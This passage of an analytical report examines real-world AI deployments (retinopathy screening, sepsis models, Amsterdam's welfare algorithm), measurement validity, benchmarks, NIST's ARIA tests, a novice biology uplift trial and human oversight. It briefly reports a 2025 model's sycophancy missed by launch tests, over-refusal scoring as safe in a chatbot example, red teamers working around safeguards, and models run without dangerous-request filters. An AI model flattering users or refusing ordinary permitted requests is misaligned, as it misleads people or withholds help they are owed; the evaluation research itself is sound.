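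Google's researchers then amended the study protocol. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede writes that they did so "in response to our observations." An eye specialist would now review each rejected image alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This changed a safeguard around the model, but not the model itself. MIT Technology Review mentions adjusting the model to handle imperfect images, but only as a possibility.

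The accuracy study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), came out two years later and covered 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system caught 91.4 per cent of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 per cent for the regional specialists who checked the same images, and had almost the same rate of false alarms. So the programme that frustrated its nurses used a model that detected more disease than the specialists did. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, says the study's lessons about delivering care are more valuable than its accuracy figures.

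Google has continued with the tool, and its announcement of licences for India and Thailand sets a goal of 6 million screenings over ten years. In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the company writes that, among other lessons, it learned that good results in a controlled setting may not carry over to real clinics and that developers should monitor a model after launch. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this kind of monitoring in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checking about 1 per cent of the photographs from an Indian eye hospital. These lessons fit what Beede and colleagues saw, but Google draws them from its whole experience with the tool, so we cannot attribute the monitoring to the Thai fieldwork alone.

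### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague and doctors often miss them. In 2018, Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

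Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. It missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, yet raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Doctors had already treated many of the sepsis patients it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom staff had not given antibiotics in time.

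In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic's developers defined sepsis. They used billing codes to decide which past patients had it, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Rismani and colleagues identified a similar hazard on paper for the Dutch tool for premature babies, but Epic's model was already in use. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers in a later Michigan study suspected that some of the health data fed into the model also reflected doctors' suspicions.

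The model's accuracy also varied from place to place. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that the model's AUC across published tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

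Epic released a second version in August 2022. The company changed the training target by replacing its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. It also changed the type of model and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. It credited doctors from leading healthcare organisations with helping it choose the new definition. The criticism may have influenced the later stages of the work, but no public record shows that it did.

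The new version of the sepsis model predicts sepsis better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

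The new version is still hard to use. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case that developed within the next twelve hours. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can get one. At Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

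Even the improved target depends on what staff do. The 2026 study counted patients as cases only if they had both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the prediction look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found that sepsis rates had not risen after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion less likely.

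### Repair work at Duke

Duke University Hospital built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and introduced it in the emergency department in 2018. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines how staff took it up. Elish and Watkins use "repair work" to mean the unplanned work staff do to make a new tool fit their actual job.

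Sepsis Watch's warnings reached doctors through a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, who watched the scores on a tablet, looked into the high ones and telephoned the emergency doctor. This spared doctors more pop-up alarms, but it put the nurse in an awkward position. She had to give advice by phone about a patient whom only the doctor had seen, in a hospital where doctors usually advise nurses.

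The nurses worked out how to make these calls succeed. They read the patient's chart first so they could answer questions, called when the doctor was likely to be less busy, and learned to phrase a warning so that it did not sound like a challenge. None of this was in the software, and the designers had not planned most of it.

Selbst and colleagues describe an older case in which two similar hospitals bought CT scanners. At each hospital, radiologists and technicians used the new machine to continue a struggle over who was in charge. At Duke, the nurses' tact helped prevent such conflict. Their repairs changed how the score reached the doctor but did not change the model, so this is not a documented change in technical work. A manager who looked only at the model's accuracy would not see that the tool depended on the nurses, and might cut their hours.

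Elish and Watkins relied on interviews and observation at one hospital. Their evidence explains how the tool became usable there but cannot show how many patients benefited.

### Where deployment went well

The best results for a sepsis tool come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other flagged patients, after adjustment for how ill they were.

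A companion study by Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts, an unusually high share for a hospital alarm. TREWS prompted doctors to respond inside the patient's record and showed the reasons for its warning, so they could judge the alert without searching for data.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, although people often call this work a trial. Doctors who responded quickly to an alert may also have been more attentive in other ways or had clearer cases. The researchers could adjust for what the records contained but not for everything a doctor saw at the bedside. The studies provide good evidence that a sepsis tool can work when staff use it, but they do not establish how many lives TREWS saved. They also do not report any technical decision that the developers reversed because of a social finding.

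Even Epic's first model may have helped in the right setting. Researchers at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without the model's alerts, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director presented the result as good news for the product. The pharmacists may account for part of the improvement, and the model may also have been more accurate in Cleveland than in Michigan.

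More recent tools hold a conversation, so their results depend on what the user types. In the laboratory, chatbots could identify medical problems with 95 per cent accuracy, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Volunteers who asked the chatbots about a problem got worse results than a Google search gave, because of how they phrased their questions. The volunteers were members of the public, but a trained nurse might have known which symptoms to mention.

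### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to avoid the failures of earlier systems when the city began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. In a national scandal that came to light that year, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story from city documents and interviews.

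When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if it looks wrong. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more real errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

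The city's data scientists chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's help, describes two weaknesses in this data in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The label "investigation worthy" was partly a matter of opinion, and more than half of the training cases carried it, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

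In 2022, the city ran the model on recent applications, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports' figures for this first version show that the size of the bias depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
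| Share of all applicants whom it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those it flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

A model can be fair on the city's measure and still leave non-Dutch applicants who need no investigation more likely to face one than their Dutch counterparts. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones to deserve investigation. Suppose that a corrected model wrongly flags 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, which makes it fair on the city's measure. The 15 Dutch applicants come from the 53 who need no investigation,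 a risk of 28 per cent. The 15 non-Dutch applicants come from only 40, a risk of 38 per cent. The gap between 47 and 60 per cent may also partly reflect the investigators' prejudices. A statistician can work out these consequences but cannot say which measure a welfare office ought to prefer.

To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to people of non-Western nationality who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western nationals. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. It was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But it became less fair on the last measure in the table, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

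The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In response to the council's feedback, the city reduced the number of variables, dropping some that could introduce bias, including age. But the members opposed the whole project. In March 2022, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They pointed out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate". The project's manager thought the council was too emotional about welfare to ever approve the project, and the city went ahead.

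The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than foreigners.

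The model's threshold was too low for ordinary applicants because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, but nobody has convincingly explained why the bias reversed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

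The project team asked for about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

Smart Check has the fullest record of changed decisions of any case here. The city changed the model's inputs in response to the council's objections, changed the training weights in response to its own bias test, and ended the deployment because of the pilot results. But the council actually wanted the city to stop before trying the model on real people, and the city did not.

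Stopping did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers, who according to its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Loek Berkers, one of Smart Check's data scientists, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, with its own bias. Selbst and colleagues advise strong resistance to new technology when nobody can model its setting properly, but they give less attention to the harm that the old arrangement may already be doing. Council members wanted the city to deal instead with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and the distrust that recipients faced. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

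### Would better test data have been enough?

An engineer might reply that these were ordinary validation failures. The developers tested their models on the wrong data, and better data would have exposed the problems before anyone suffered.

The objection is mostly right about Epic's first model. Researchers found its weakness by comparing its scores with hospital records, without needing to watch anyone at work. The second version, with a better target and local tuning, was more accurate at all four health systems. The objection also applies to Smart Check's threshold, which the city could have set properly with a realistic sample of applicants.

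Google could have learned how many images its system would reject by testing it on photographs from busy, dimly lit Thai clinics. But the photographs would not have shown what happened to a patient after a rejection, or that nurses would discourage patients from joining the study. Beede and colleagues learned these things by visiting the clinics.

Test data is less useful when deploying the model changes the data. If an alert leads a doctor to order antibiotics, it affects which patients later count as having had sepsis, and no dataset from before the launch can include that effect. A hospital can look for the effect after launch, as Wong, Currey and colleagues did, but it has to study its staff as well as the model. At Duke, it was unclear whether an emergency doctor would listen to a nurse on the telephone, and patient records could not have shown this.

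The objection does not answer the Participation Council's main complaint. With perfect test data, Amsterdam would have known how many blameless people the model would send to investigators. The city would still have had to decide whether that number was acceptable when 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and which groups should bear the burden.

An engineer could widen "validation" to include trials with real staff and patients. Validation would then cover the Thai clinics and Duke too, and the objection would differ little from what Selbst and colleagues recommend. Some developers already work this way. Google Research tested AMIE, its conversational medical system, on simulated cases and patient actors before studying it with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Such trials take longer than a test on stored records, but eight months in 11 clinics is a small effort for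 a tool that its owner hopes to use for millions of screenings.

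## Proxies and tests that measure the wrong thing

Epic's developers could not observe sepsis directly, so they used clinicians' actions as a substitute. Amsterdam's developers used investigators' opinions because they could not observe whether an application deserved investigation. Psychologists and political scientists have had the same problem for much longer with intelligence and democracy, and they have developed ways to check whether a substitute is good enough. The same checks apply to the tests that developers use to judge whether a language model is safe.

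### Constructs, proxies and validity

A construct is something a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as health need or harmfulness. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these terms from the social sciences to computing. They argue that many harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between construct and proxy, and that computer scientists often miss this mismatch because they treat the two as the same.

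One of their examples is Universal Credit, the British benefits system. Its software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid during a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then receive too little benefit. The software added correctly, but wages within that window were a poor proxy for monthly income.

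A good measure must be reliable and valid. In the social sciences, a measure is reliable if it gives similar results each time, as long as the thing being measured has not changed. Engineers use the word differently, to describe a part that meets its requirements. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, which suggests that the measure was unreliable.

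Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. To illustrate them, suppose a developer uses the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses as a proxy for how harmful the chatbot is.

| Kind of validity | What a researcher asks | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chatbot that refuses every request, even for a recipe, gets a perfect score, which looks wrong |
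| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Refusals leave out bad advice on innocent questions |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Experts who read the conversations should rank chatbots in a similar order |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different construct? | The score also rises if a chatbot refuses whatever it fails to understand |
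| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the measure did not use? | Chatbots with better scores should lead to fewer reports of harm from users |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe? | Removing a model's safety training should lower its score |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Developers train chatbots to refuse more, and a nurse cannot get an answer about overdoses |

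Developers can easily overlook gaps in what a test covers, as when OpenAI's launch tests for a 2025 model missed its sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of truth. Agreement between measures can also be misleading. COMPAS, an American score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that it would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but all of these scores would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

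Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a construct with several competing meanings. When engineers argue about those meanings in mathematical terms, as they could have done over Amsterdam's choice of measure, the people the system affects have little chance to take part.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a bad proxy in AI comes from American healthcare. Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and enrol them in programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms, which affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of need.

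Cost was a flawed proxy for illness. Sick people generally need more care, which costs money, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

This can happen even when the algorithm's score predicts every patient's cost exactly. Suppose a health system serves two districts and has two places in its programme. In Northside, which has plenty of clinics, each serious health problem leads to $1,000 of care a year. In Southside, which has few clinics, the same problem leads to $500.

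| Patient | Serious health problems | Predicted and actual cost | Place by cost | Place by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside 1 | 8 | $8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Northside 2 | 6 | $6,000 | Yes | No |
| Northside 3 | 4 | $4,000 | No | No |
| Southside 1 | 8 | $4,000 | No | Yes |
| Southside 2 | 6 | $3,000 | No | No |
| Southside 3 | 4 | $2,000 | No | No |

If an engineer compared predicted costs with actual costs, the score would look perfect in both districts. But Southside 1 has the same score as Northside 3 despite having twice as many health problems, and ranking by cost gives both places to Northside. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the cost predictions already have no error.

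In the real case, 17.7 per cent of the patients who qualified for extra help were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5 per cent. This estimate does not show how many patients would have become healthier.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, which the algorithm was not built to predict. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this was a test of predictive validity. The low share of Black patients was also a warning about discriminant validity, because Black Americans have worse health on average and a measure of need should have picked out more of them.

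The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and then worked with the researchers on a new training target. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and an experimental version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this measured bias by 84 per cent. The experiment changed only the target, so the new target accounts for the improvement.

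This is good evidence that a social finding can lead to a technical repair, and the published article records both. But the article documents an experiment, not a change to the product hospitals were using. There seems to be no public record of which version the manufacturer later sold, or whether more Black patients received help.

The new target also leaves a second proxy in place. Jacobs and Wallach describe the programmes as aiming to help the patients who will benefit most, whom the designers assume to be those with the greatest needs. Cost was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. A patient with eight illnesses may gain less from extra appointments than one with three illnesses that a doctor could bring under control. Health records can also be incomplete, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. A target based on diagnoses could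 therefore repeat part of the original error.

Predicted cost would still be the right measure for a health system that only wanted to forecast its spending. The validity of a measure depends on how people use it, so a score that is sound for budgeting can be unfair when used to guide patient care.

### What a benchmark score means

Developers mostly test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is a proxy for some broader ability or tendency, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper mostly by researchers at Microsoft, that evaluating these systems is therefore a kind of measurement problem that social scientists already study.

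They propose separating four things that test designers often treat as one: the broad idea, an exact definition of it, the instruments for measuring it, and the resulting measurements. One of their examples is text that demeans social groups. The broad idea covers any group and any sort of insult. To define it, researchers might choose particular groups and list patterns of language to look for, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. The instruments would include instructions for the people who label the text and a rule for adding up the patterns they find. The measurements are the totals for each system.

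The separation lets people without technical training challenge the definition before anyone builds the test. For instance, disabled people might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". That omission would be much harder to spot in a finished benchmark, where they would have to infer the definition from code and thousands of labelled examples.

Wallach and colleagues criticise two widely used stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going almost directly from a general idea of stereotypes to a test. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding of a stereotype, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as one. Researchers testing whether a model repeats its training data have to make similar choices, such as how long a matching passage must be and whether a translation counts as a copy. These choices can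 matter in disputes over privacy and copyright.

Wallach and colleagues argue that when developers check their tests against labelled data, they cover only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels may be poor measurements themselves. The health algorithm supports their argument, because accurate records of cost did not make cost a valid measure of need.

Wallach and colleagues also respond to the objection that existing tests work well enough, arguing that these tests are no longer sufficient as companies use AI in more settings. Whether a test is sufficient depends on its purpose. A developer comparing two versions of the same model may learn something from a crude benchmark if its flaws affect both versions equally, but a claim that a model is safe enough to release needs much stronger evidence that the test is valid. Wallach and colleagues do not claim that better measurements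 will inevitably improve how companies develop or use AI.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined how 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences handle these questions. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested definitions because they tried to measure ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

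Convenient test questions can give a misleading picture of ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers, so a high score is weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

Models may also have seen the questions before. They did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues think the original questions had probably entered the models' training data, so the old scores would partly measure memory. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but are more cautious about using it to support claims about logical reasoning.

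Their recommendations include testing for leaked questions, sampling tasks deliberately instead of using whatever is available, and studying the wrong answers to see what caused them. For example, if a model loses marks for putting a correct answer in the wrong format, the score partly measures formatting.

The review shows how often designers fail to provide evidence of validity, but a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never explained why. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same paper. More importantly for safety, the review covers conference papers and may leave out tests that companies develop and release themselves.

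### Three layers of evaluation

Even a valid test of a model measures only part of what determines harm. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) draws on Leveson's work on system safety and proposes evaluating AI at three layers.

The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or see its outputs. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

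In the case of misinformation, a capability test can show how often a model makes false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and whether the product marks them as AI-generated, so researchers have to study the product's users. Researchers could not measure damage to public trust by counting false statements, and that damage may also depend on whether a country has strong fact-checking organisations.

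The layers need not happen in order. Researchers can study users while engineers test the model, and can use forecasts or experience with similar technology to look for wider effects before launch. But systemic effects are hard to measure because society changes in many other ways at the same time. If trust in newspapers falls, for example, researchers still have to work out how much of the fall is due to AI.

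Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of in October 2023, though they may have missed some. Most were at the capability layer, and three-quarters tested text. They found four for audio and none for video. Evaluations of even a well-studied harm could leave large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, 17 per cent covered bias about gender and occupation, but there was no comparable coverage of traits such as disability, age or religion.

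### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST, the US standards agency, has built a test programme called ARIA around this gap. The *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, by NIST staff and associates (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), states that existing approaches do not adequately consider systemic impacts or how people use AI, and cites Weidinger and colleagues for the point. The programme is a documented change in how a government institute tests AI, but the citation doesn't show whether the research prompted it or helped justify a plan NIST already had.

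*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. ARIA tests each application in three ways. In model testing, staff give it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make its safeguards fail. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task and then answer questions about the experience. Trained assessors also judge the conversations.

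The pilot used harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones, which let NIST run tests without exposing anyone to dangerous material. A television guide had to discuss a series without revealing later episodes, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing places or routes. But these proxies may not be valid. Someone who wants to avoid spoilers, for example, has no reason to work around the safeguard. Red teamers do try to work around it, but a system's success at withholding spoilers from them may still be a poor guide to how well it would protect dangerous information.

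NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. They run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because they did different tasks. Comparing different tests of the same application is more useful. Scripted prompts made the travel planner and television guide look safer than ordinary use did, but made the meal planner look more dangerous, so a developer could not correct for the difference by assuming that real use is always worse.

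The results are too few to show how often scripted tests mislead. The scripts contained between three and eight prompts per task, and different prompts might have produced different scores. In field testing, users of the travel and meal planners also reported less risk than the assessors did. The users may have missed mistakes, but the scores can't establish this because the two groups answered different questions.

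Government institutes had adopted more of these ideas by the end of 2026. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which organisations can use to design tests of an AI system's effects in their own setting. In September, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates commercial models, lists construct validity among its open questions. Its staff note that claims about an AI system's abilities often do not match what the benchmark measured.

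Much of this work is voluntary or still under development. ARIA's pilot rules barred participants from using their involvement in advertising or making claims about performance. An international guide to good evaluation practice from NAAIMES (2026), available from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, does not cover how to interpret results, even though people can make invalid claims based on valid scores.

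Developers have contributed people and money to this research. Google DeepMind employees proposed the three layers, and Microsoft researchers helped bring measurement theory to AI. But these publications do not show that either company changed a release decision because a safety test had poor validity, or that developers now routinely test their main models at all three layers.

### The novice biology trial

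Leading AI models do very well on written questions about laboratory work, sometimes better than experts. Developers and governments worry that such models could help beginners misuse biology. A question-and-answer test is only a proxy for that danger, because a beginner must also understand the answer, notice mistakes and carry out the work by hand.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The staff who judged the results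 did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The researchers also found no statistically significant difference on any single task when they included everyone who had entered the trial.

This result does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The uncertainty range around the main result runs from a large reduction in success to a rate more than two and a half times as high.

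Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

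Unlike a test of the model alone, the trial compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. On one task, 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If developers had counted every success in the AI group as evidence of danger, they would have attributed to the models much that people could do without them.

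The trial also shows where users failed to get help from the models. Models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to correct them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Over time, the AI group became less convinced that the models were useful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

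Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results. Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful a model is to beginners, because experts write the questions in technical language. The trial may also underestimate what beginners with more practice using AI could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over its design.

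The result may not hold for later models. Most of the work used models available in June 2025, and one newer model arrived only a few sessions before the end. By December 2026, developers had released much stronger systems. Users may also have become better at asking for help, and developers can connect models to specialised tools or laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst risk from advanced AI.

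How much the result changes will depend on what held the beginners back. If it was wrong answers, a more accurate model could help them a great deal. If it was the difficulty of learning physical skills from text, a model that scores higher on written questions might make little difference until it could watch someone work and correct them. The trial found signs of both problems. Later researchers could use its record of each participant's progress to separate them, but they would have to rerun the experiment with newer models. If developers must decide whether to release a model before those results arrive, a reassuring result from an old trial is weak grounds for dismissing a worrying result from a new capability test.

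## Human oversight as it works in practice

When tests cannot show that a model is safe, a common remedy is to have a person check its output. For example, a doctor signs a prescription that software drafted, or a programmer approves each command before an AI agent runs it. People also judge models' answers during training, but "overseer" usually means someone who works with a system already in use. The assumption is that having someone who can approve or reject an AI's output makes the system safer.

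This is true only under certain conditions. The overseer has to be paying attention when a bad output arrives and know enough to recognise it. She needs time to stop it before it does harm, and the authority to ensure that her refusal is followed. She also needs an incentive to refuse, because approving is quicker and rarely draws complaints. The doctor in the STPA example had the authority but lacked the knowledge and the time.

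### The ironies of automation

Engineers encountered these problems in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits long before they encountered them in AI. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It describes a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. Because the designer cannot automate everything, the operators are left mainly with watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and both tasks can be harder than the work that was automated.

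Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Some managers made operators log readings so that they would stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, although somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Taking over is also hard because skills fade. An operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, just when a fault calls for more skill than usual. The operator also knows little about what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room up to half an hour early to get a feel for it, whereas an operator called in by an alarm has to act at once on very little information.

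Bainbridge's most serious irony is also the most relevant to advanced AI. A company automates a decision because a computer makes it better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check the computer. The operator can't follow each decision, since the computer weighs more factors and works faster. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the task, he has no good basis for that either. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest where checking an answer takes the same judgement as producing it. It is weaker where checking is easier, as when a programmer runs code he could not have written to see whether it works.

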